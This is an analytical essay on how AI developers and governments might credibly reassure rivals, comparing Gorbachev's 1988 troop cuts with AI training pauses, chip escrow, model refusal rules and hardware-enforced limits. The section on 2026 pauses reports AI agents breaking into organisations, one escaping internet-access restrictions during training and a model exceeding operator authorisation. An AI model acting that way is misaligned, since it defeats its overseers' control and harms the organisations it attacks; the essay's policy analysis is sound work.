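On 7 December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people, roughly a tenth, within two years, without asking for anything in return. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. Soviet forces there would shrink by 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks. Total cuts across eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union would come to 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft.

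The choice of units mattered as much as the numbers. Gorbachev promised to withdraw troops trained and equipped to force their way across rivers. An army needs such troops to invade West Germany but hardly needs them to defend East Germany. He could have saved money by cutting other units, and a leader planning an attack would have kept these.

The announcement surprised American intelligence. Douglas MacEachin, who led the CIA's analysis of the Soviet Union, told a Senate committee at the time that if his analysts had predicted such a cut a week earlier, people would have called them crazy. The surprise is some evidence that the signal was informative, because the CIA had not expected any Soviet government, hostile or not, to make such a cut.

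Western beliefs changed unevenly. Andrew Goodpaster, a retired general who had commanded NATO forces, called the announcement the most significant step since the founding of the alliance. But Brent Scowcroft, the new president's national security adviser, said in January 1989 that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within NATO. By NATO's November 1988 count, the Warsaw Pact had 51,500 tanks and NATO had 16,424. Removing 10,000 would leave the Pact with about 2.5 tanks for every NATO tank, down from about 3.1.

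A US National Intelligence Estimate from April 1989 recorded the same disagreement. Some analysts thought Gorbachev's policies were mainly tactical and meant to give a weak economy a breathing space. Others saw a fundamental change in how Soviet leaders understood their interests. The cuts fitted both explanations and so did not settle the question of long-term purpose, since a hostile government that expected to recover in ten years might also have sold off its tanks.

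American estimates of the Soviet army's capabilities soon changed. In September 1989 an intelligence assessment concluded that NATO would have significantly more warning of an attack than analysts had assumed in 1984. Western officials could accept this conclusion without deciding whether Gorbachev was sincere, because an army that has disbanded its forward tank divisions needs time to replace them, whatever its leader wants. Many of the remaining doubts about his intentions faded only later that year, when he let communist governments in eastern Europe fall. By then it was impossible to say how much of the change in Western opinion the troop cuts had caused.

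### Why a missing tank says more than a paused training run

A tank has few civilian uses, so removing one reduces military power and little else. Western analysts could count tanks from satellites, and journalists watched some of the first ones leave Hungary by train in April 1989. Restoring a disbanded division would have meant finding crews, rebuilding its command and moving thousands of vehicles west, all where NATO could see it.

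A paused training run has none of these properties. The company keeps its chips, its staff and the half-trained model. It can restart within days, and outsiders cannot easily tell if it has. The rival also does not know what the company gave up, because nobody can predict which abilities another month of training would have produced.

An unbuilt data centre is closer to a missing tank, because a rival can see an empty field in a satellite photograph and filling it takes many months. If a company cancelled a large site and did not rent the same capacity elsewhere, it would give up computing power that it could not recover quickly. The signal would be costly because the site would also have served ordinary customers, and it would still not show what the remaining chips were doing.

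Weapons can be moved out of view without being destroyed. Before the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, the Soviet army moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Ural Mountains, outside the area the treaty covered. Western governments eventually saw the stores because rows of tanks are hard to hide. A developer could move a paused AI project to another building by copying files, which would be harder to detect.

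### What early company restraint signalled

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, saying that people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November. The nine-month delay gave researchers time to study the risks. But two graduate students built a similar model before the full release, which showed how little a single company can hold back when others know the method.

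*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was an early attempt to analyse such decisions as costly signals. It applied Quek's four mechanisms to AI. Public promises to test models would tie a sender's hands, for example, and keeping accounts of how data centres use their chips would impose installment costs. One of its case studies covered the release of large language models.

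Anthropic had a version of its Claude model in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, several months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The CSET report interpreted the delay as a credible signal because Anthropic gave up early revenue to avoid adding to a rush in which companies might neglect safety. The report contrasted this with the long safety document that OpenAI published alongside GPT-4. It considered the document a real attempt to signal caution, but one overshadowed by the commercial frenzy that followed ChatGPT.

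This is a reasonable interpretation of Anthropic's attitude to safety in 2022. But the delay does not show whether Anthropic's work had a strategic aim, because a company with a military sponsor could also have delayed its chatbot, and would have minded the lost revenue less. Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to wait. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional. A foreign government can therefore read a signal into a decision that the company made without considering that government.

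### The pauses of 2026

In a more dramatic case of restraint, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported the pause on 18 August, when the company's largest planned run was also on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later.

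Anthropic also slowed some of its work after its models broke into three organisations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

A longer interruption at OpenAI followed in September. An agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in additional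 safeguards.

On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what its operators had authorised. But the model still existed, and shelving its release did not determine who might use it inside the company or the US government.

All these pauses were weak signals of purpose for the same reason. A company with a military sponsor would also stop training a system that escaped its controls, because an army has no use for a weapon it can't control. A rival that saw a pause therefore should not change its estimate of whether the company had a military sponsor. The rival might reasonably worry less about accidents, or worry more, since it had learned that they were serious enough to stop work at a leading company.

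The pauses also met few of Osgood's conditions. The companies described them mostly as responses to failures, and did not present them as concessions to a rival. They did not invite Chinese developers to pause too, and gave foreign governments no way to check that training had stopped. A two-week pause also gives up little of a lead. An American company six months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor would keep more than 90 per cent of its lead.

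Dario Amodei came closer to a deliberate initiative in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of AI progress across the industry, and seek global cooperation. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him, according to the news agency ANI. But Anthropic committed on its own only to admitting evaluators, which does not slow development. A month later, METR found that Anthropic's development had been speeding up. That would have given a Chinese official who had welcomed the essay good reason to wonder what Amodei meant by "pacing".

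The American government undercut whatever reassurance the companies had offered. President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and promised never to "stifle" AI. Because a rival fears the state behind the company, a voluntary pause is less convincing when that state's leader opposes slowing down. The pause might have been more convincing if Washington had ordered it, or had promised not to seek access to the models that companies held back.

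Beijing may not have interpreted all this as it ought to have. Xiao's study of Chinese military writing about AlphaGo suggests that officers may regard a private company's models as an American state asset. If so, they would see a shelved model as something the United States still has. But a study of reactions to a Go-playing system cannot show whether a safety pause ten years later reassured anyone.

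### Receivers who have already made up their minds

Even a large concession may fail to persuade the people it is meant to reassure. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested this in *The Price of Peace* with two survey experiments on members of the American public. The experiments concerned the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which Iran accepted intrusive inspections and limits on uranium enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. The researchers suspected that people accept evidence that fits their worldview and find reasons to dismiss evidence that does not, whereas standard theories assume that everyone interprets a costly concession the same way.

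The results showed that the people most likely to change their beliefs in response to Iran's concessions were those who needed reassurance least. People who were deeply suspicious of Iran to begin with changed their beliefs less, so the concessions left the two groups further apart.

A calculation shows how this might happen inside a receiving government. Suppose one official thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that an AI developer has a strategic aim, and another thinks the chance is 40 per cent. Both think that 90 per cent of benign developers would cancel a large data centre to reassure a rival. The first official thinks that half of strategic developers would do the same. The second suspects a trick and puts that figure at 85 per cent. When the developer cancels the data centre, the first official's estimate that it is strategic falls to 9 per cent, and the second's falls only to 39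 per cent. Had the second official used the first's figure of 50 per cent for strategic developers, his estimate would have fallen to 27 per cent.

His reasoning may be rational, since a person who believes the other side is cunning should expect it to send misleading signals. But if he is wrong, no amount of the same evidence will do much to correct him.

*Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment with American participants, found that people treat the mobilisation of even a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of hostility, but do not see the removal of a large part as conciliatory. If officials react the same way, one new military contract could outweigh months of restraint by an AI company. Government officials also usually interpret signals as a group. In another experiment, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than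 individuals did, and changed it less when they received new information.

These experiments do not measure how Chinese officials judge American AI companies, and the second is hard to reconcile fully with the history of 1988 and 1989. Gorbachev's cuts did impress some Western officials, although many doubted him for months. American intelligence could watch the withdrawal by satellite for years, whereas survey participants read a short description. A sender whose restraint lasts and leaves visible traces can therefore expect better results than the experiments suggest, but a two-week pause gives the receiver little more evidence than the participants had.

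Kertzer and colleagues conclude that the sender of a signal needs to know something about its audience's outlook. Before making a sacrifice, a company could ask Chinese researchers which ones they would find convincing. It might learn that they care more about who has access to a model than about when it goes on sale.

### The case for restraint, and the fear that rivals will catch up

In several recent arguments for American "restraint", the word means something other than slower AI development. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and suggests that Washington adopt this as formal doctrine. He also wants Washington to avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that look like an attempt to subjugate others. But he would have the United States keep investing so that it does not fall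 far behind, and protect its data centres by hiding, dispersing and hardening them.

Mazarr bases this on a prediction that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. No single moment would then give one country the chance to dominate the rest, and neither side would have a good reason to strike first. If he is right, the United States can reassure China about how it will use AI without slowing down. If progress is sudden, the promises he proposes would have to hold just when breaking them would bring the greatest advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja would also see the hardened data centres he proposes as a sign of hostile intent.

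In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" in yet another sense, to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to the economy at home. They argue that nuclear weapons and geography keep the United States safe, so a Chinese lead in AI matters only if it becomes large enough to threaten the American homeland. They favour lighter regulation and heavy investment in computing power, energy and supply chains.

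A withdrawal of American forces from Asia would be as easy to see as Gorbachev's, and might reassure Beijing considerably. But Lonergan and Jensen also propose replacing some soldiers with AI-controlled drones. Chinese planners would see fewer ships and bases and a faster-growing AI industry, and could conclude that Washington was pursuing the same aims with different weapons.

*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025) proposes a stronger form of self-restraint, arguing that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding the race altogether. The usual objection is that a rival would catch up. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, judges that Chinese laboratories are probably well placed to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence. American models may also help them do so.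 The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cites an April 2026 White House memorandum, which found that organisations based mainly in China were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, or train their own systems on those models' answers.

Companies have an interest in exaggerating this danger. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, while answering the Senate's questions about a Facebook privacy scandal in 2018, said that restrictions on facial recognition would make the United States fall behind China. A self-serving argument can still be correct, particularly if a pause lasts long enough to matter.

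The prospect that a rival will catch up does help with reassurance, though, because a Chinese government that expects to draw level has less reason to fear an American monopoly, and so less reason to attack. If an American company paused for six months and lost its whole lead, Beijing would not need to decide whether the company had been honest about its office assistant. But Washington would then have to worry about what China intended to do with its new position, and if it suspected the worst, it would not allow the pause to last that long.

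Osgood's answer to this problem was to keep each step small and wait for a response before taking a larger one. That works best when both sides can see how far apart they are. In another report, published in August, CNAS (2026) warned that the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work, might be neither distinct nor observable. A sender could then take a step it believed was small and find out too late that it had given up its lead, or keep offering small steps after its rival had decided they no longer mattered.

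## Can the sender make strategic use harder instead of proving intent?

A sender can keep its full lead but limit what it could do with it. The rival then has less need to know whether the office-assistant company, or the government behind it, has a strategic aim. After Gorbachev disbanded his forward tank divisions, NATO could count on more warning of an attack, whatever he intended. A constraint on AI would work the same way if it made hostile use slow, expensive or impossible for any leader, including one who took office after the promise.

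Patell and Guest call the strongest version a foreclosure guarantee, meaning an action after which the United States would find it very difficult or impossible to threaten another country's survival. The United States could guarantee that its AI systems lack certain abilities, such as designing new kinds of weapon or carrying out devastating cyberattacks, or that they would refuse to use those abilities even if their operators ordered it. A rival that fully believed such a guarantee would no longer fear being overpowered. Most of their other proposals are weaker, and would only make betrayal harder or give the United States more to lose from it.

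### Chips held in another country

In an escrow, an independent third party holds an asset and returns it only if the owner keeps an agreement. The United States and Iran used one in January 1981 to end the hostage crisis. The United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The Algerian bank began to release the money once the 52 American hostages had left Iran.

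That exchange took about a day, but a promise not to abuse an AI advantage has no natural end. If the sender gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and break its promise afterwards. Patell and Guest therefore suggest a deposit that the owner can use while somebody else holds it. The United States would house many AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The host could stop the chips working without special technology. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), if the chips are in one facility, its operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point.

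The deposit could also be returned a fixed number of years after AI reached an agreed level of ability. This would give the rival time to negotiate or catch up, but no protection afterwards.

A government with overwhelming power might take its chips back by force. The host could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, so the aggressor would have to strike both countries at once. This depends on the host being willing to act, and a close American ally might not dare to seize the chips. A friend of China might seize them even if there had been no breach. A cyberattack that nobody could trace for months would leave even an impartial host unsure what to do.

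The chips' location is easier to establish. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a method that measures how long a chip takes to answer signals from servers at known sites. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years.

American politicians want this kind of tracking for a different reason: to keep smuggled chips out of China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's trade association had called the idea "potentially infeasible", but that a congressman said the company had privately told him it could be done. Nvidia will now require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia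 faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach a chip-tracking bill to the annual defence act. These measures would show where a chip is, but not what it is doing.

American policy is also moving away from anything like an escrow. In November the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. An escrow would require Washington to send large numbers of these chips to a country chosen because Washington did not control it.

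### When the prize outgrows the deposit

Suppose the United States houses a million chips abroad. At $30,000 each they are worth $30 billion, and losing them would cost another $20 billion in work they would have done before replacements arrived, for a total of $50 billion. If a government with a strategic aim could gain $40 billion by exploiting its AI lead today, breaking its promise would leave it $10 billion worse off, so it would keep the promise.

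The power shift problem arises when AI improves and the prize grows, in this example tenfold to $400 billion. The stake is still $50 billion, so betrayal now brings a net gain of $350 billion. To deter it, the government would have to keep at least 8 million chips abroad, roughly 60 per cent of what Nvidia had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's estimate.

The example favours escrow because it assumes that the host is certain to seize the chips. If the chance of seizure were 70 per cent, the expected loss would be $35 billion, and the deposit would fail even before the prize had grown. The example also assumes that chips keep their price, but a country whose AI had made its factories far more productive might replace a million chips cheaply.

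After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, other countries froze a much larger sum, about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. The case is an imperfect test, because nobody had announced the penalty beforehand and Russia's foreign minister said that no one had predicted it. But even actually losing access to the money did not make Russia end the war, which it has continued for years since the freeze.

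Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Chips have some advantage because they may become more valuable as the AI that runs on them improves. If each chip's value to its owner also rose tenfold, the original million would again be enough. A strategic sender could still stop adding new chips to the deposit shortly before it broke its promise, although the rival might notice and take it as a warning.

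### Models that refuse

A model specification is a document describing how a developer intends a model to behave. Developers train the model to follow it, with imperfect results. Patell and Guest propose adding a rule to respect other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter. A model trained on this rule should refuse to plan the overthrow of a foreign government.

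A related rule in Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models forbids them from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate military or economic control. But a war ordered by an elected president might not count as illegitimate. The company also says that the constitution covers its general-access models and does not fully fit some specialised ones, which are the models a foreign government would worry about most.

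Users often find ways around a model's refusals, and anyone who holds the weights can cheaply remove the refusals by fine-tuning. The sender would therefore have to show that the original model refuses and that nobody has altered it since. Patell and Guest think the rule would still be some evidence of good intentions, and that government procedures could make it harder to drop. Officials could commit to announcing any change, auditing every version without the rule, and letting as few people as possible use such versions. These steps would slow a government that wanted to break its word, and more people would know it was doing so.

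The Pentagon would probably resist. It punished Anthropic over two much narrower exceptions, and a general rule about sovereignty could interfere with ordinary war planning.

### Laws on first strikes and secret programmes

Patell and Guest use "first strike" to mean an attack, nuclear or not, that is designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have ordered limited attacks without asking it, including air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. The War Powers Resolution requires a president who orders such an attack to report it within 48 hours and end the fighting within 60 days unless Congress approves, but an AI-enabled first strike might be over before the report was due.

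One proposal is a law that would require the president to consult Congress before using force against another state. The wording would matter. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation "involving members of the armed forces" that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. A first strike by autonomous weapons might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and last only a few hours.

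A president might also exploit an AI advantage secretly. The law normally requires notice to the congressional intelligence committees before a covert action, but the president can limit notice to eight senior members, or delay it and explain the delay later. Congress could set a fixed deadline for notice and require that more committees receive it. The defence secretary can also restrict what Congress learns about the most secret weapons programmes. Patell and Guest propose ending this exemption for weapons derived from AI. They also propose appointing senior officials with a record of restraint.

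Legal limits address the type shift problem better than a president's word does, because a successor with different aims would have to repeal or evade them. But Congress might approve of the attack, and a foreign government can't learn from a statute what happens in a classified briefing. None of the three bills that Patell and Guest cite as models became law. A Chinese sender would have even less to offer, since China's legislature doesn't independently check the Communist Party's leaders.

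### Weapons that only respond

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on their use for attack. Such a weapon might fire only after its sensors detected an enemy attack. Patell and Guest set three conditions for it to reassure a rival. The rival must be able to check that the limit is real, such weapons must make up a large share of the arsenal, and it must be impossible for either side to fool the sensors. Both sides have a reason to try, because the owner could unlock the weapon by faking an attack and the enemy could keep it locked by hiding a real one.

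A limit on where a weapon works would be simpler. A missile could disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, and it would have to determine only its location, not who started the war. Nuclear weapons already carry electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, such as by a rogue officer, but the locks don't restrain a government that has the codes.

A promise to build only defensive weapons could worsen the fear it was meant to ease. An American shield that could stop every Chinese missile would leave China exposed to the rest of the American arsenal. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 partly because of this danger.

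Automatic degradation would punish a first strike instead of preventing it. If sensors detected one, a switch might cut the power to the attacker's own military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025. The sanctions returned automatically in law the next month, but governments still had to carry them out, and Iran, Russia and China called the step invalid.

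A machine would remove that dependence but create a worse danger. A false alarm, perhaps one an enemy arranged, could disable a country's defences during a crisis. An override would prevent this, but an aggressor could use it too.

### Chips that enforce their own limits

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building constraints into the chips themselves. The system, which they call flexHEG, would work as follows:

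1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip, its memory and a second "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof case.
2. All data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt them and check them against a set of rules.
3. The guarantee processors on different chips exchange authenticated messages, so they can add up the operations in a training run that uses thousands of chips.
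4. The processor can block work that breaks a rule. It can also sign a statement that a run stayed below a limit, without revealing its exact size.
5. If somebody tries to open the case, the system erases its secret keys. It can also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the chip.
6. The rules change only through a signed update. The owner could hold the right to sign, or several governments could share it. A chip that misses a required update stops working.

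What this would rule out depends on the rule.

| Rule | What it could prevent | What would remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on operations in one training run | Training a larger model on these chips | Better methods that get more from the same operations |
| Model weights stay on approved chips | Copying a civilian model to a military data centre | Military work sent to the approved chips |
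| Chips run only near a known site | Moving them to a secret building | Remote use by an army |
| Training stops if a model passes a test of dangerous ability | Further training of a model that shows the ability | Models trained to hide it, and dangers nobody tests for |
| Several governments approve each large run | A run that one of them opposes | Small runs, and any run on ordinary chips |

The rule about weights matters most to the office-assistant company, because its government could otherwise copy the finished model within hours. The company could adopt it alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that owners could bind themselves for a limited period without accepting anyone else's permanent rules. The company might lock its weights to one civilian site for a year, with no way for its own managers to undo the lock. It would also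 have to keep military customers off that site, since the chips could not distinguish them from civilian ones.

FlexHEG could even help a developer share its advantage by placing a model on sealed chips in the rival's country. The rival could use the model privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the developer could not take it back. This would narrow the gap between the two countries without revealing how to build the model.

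None of these rules identifies the purpose of a computation. Petrie and colleagues point out that searching for flaws in software involves the same computation whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. A chip would also have difficulty detecting whether the drone it was flying carried packages or bombs. FlexHEG can therefore allow one use and block another only if the two involve different computations.

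### How long the chips would take

In the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), supporters of the idea hoped for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues wrote that strong physical security and sophisticated verification could take several years. A year later Ansari assessed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. He classed operation counters and built-in off-switches as plausible but lacking working prototypes, and joint approval of training runs as speculative.

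Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. If the companies had started in April 2026, the new chips would be widespread sometime between late 2031 and spring 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

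Space on the chip is a minor problem. One design for an off-switch would put 10,000 small security circuits on a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would use 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. Protecting the circuits from a government that physically holds the chips and has its own laboratories is much harder. Ansari therefore recommends aiming for chips that reliably show signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, instead of chips that nobody can break into.

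### Building around the constraint

A constraint has to be real, and the rival has to be able to check it. China would have reason to suspect a hidden back door in chips designed by an American company. Petrie and colleagues propose making the designs open and taking samples apart, as Baker and colleagues do for monitoring devices. Even if this satisfied China about the sealed chips, China would still need evidence that the United States had no large stock of ordinary ones, which is the completeness problem again.

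The sender can also build a replacement. AI systems already help to develop their successors, so a model that respects sovereignty might help to train one that does not. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each system helps to build the next only if the next has the same constraint and follows the same rule. Such a chain would be fragile. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing the constraint on intact, the constraint would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten generations. Human engineers could also train an unconstrained model without the AI's help.

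The rule could be dangerous even if it worked. Safety researchers want people to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a constraint that resists change would make such corrections harder.

Successor chips are less worrying than successor models because chip factories take years to build and are hard to hide. A state that makes its own chips could go back to making unconstrained ones, but other states would probably see this and have time to respond. A developer can train a new model in months on ordinary chips it already owns.

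Useful research may make the constraint ineffective even if no one removes it. An AI system that refuses all weapons work could still invent a better laser, sensor or material, and engineers could turn the invention into a weapon without further help from the AI. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep its models out of much of science, and scientific research is one of the main reasons for building them.

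The same difficulty affects any promise to leave another country's nuclear deterrent intact. Governments could list the technologies that threaten it today, such as advanced missile defence, but not the ones AI has yet to invent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* observes that a weaker state would discover a gap in the list only after it had fallen far behind and lost most of its bargaining power. It may therefore demand limits early to keep the two sides roughly equal. The leading state would much prefer to promise not to attack, because that would let it keep its lead.

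The chips are immature, but engineers may eventually make a sealed one that both governments trust. The more serious objection is that a limit on the chip does not apply to an invention that has left the data centre.

### What the sender would give up

Any constraint strong enough to reassure a rival would take away some of the sender's control over its own decisions. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would now accept their most speculative proposals, and they are not sure that it should. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that lets one authority disable their chips remotely, because that authority would have enormous political leverage.

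A state that can bind itself also becomes easier to coerce. If Washington could make a believable promise about sovereignty, a rival might demand others, such as one never to use AI to defend Taiwan. A foreign country that hosts the chips could use them as leverage in a trade dispute. Patell and Guest leave this problem to future research, and suggest looking for mechanisms that suit reasonable demands but are of little use for meeting other demands.

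Mistakes would be hard to correct as well. Technology that could lock in respect for sovereignty could also lock in a badly written or malicious rule. If several governments had to sign every update to the chips, a government that secretly found a way around the rules could refuse to sign the fix. It would then be the only government not bound by the rules, which is the kind of advantage the system was supposed to prevent.

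Patell and Guest's main reply is that even an incomplete constraint can help, because the rival is uncertain. Suppose Chinese officials see a 40 per cent chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first if so, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then use it against China. Together these give a 12 per cent risk, just above the 10 per cent threshold used earlier for an attack. A constraint that defeated one attempt in three would lower the risk to 8 per cent, which is enough to prevent the attack. If the officials were certain of all three, the constraint would have to defeat at least nine attempts in ten.

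The constraint also may not need to be permanent. If China expected to catch up within five years, a deposit that deterred betrayal for those five years would be enough, even if the gains from betrayal would have grown to exceed it in the sixth.

This reply is convincing about war but less so about sabotage. In the earlier example, the threshold for hacking was 2 per cent, so a constraint would have to defeat five attempts in six to bring the risk down from 12 per cent to that level. No measure a government could adopt today comes close to that rate.
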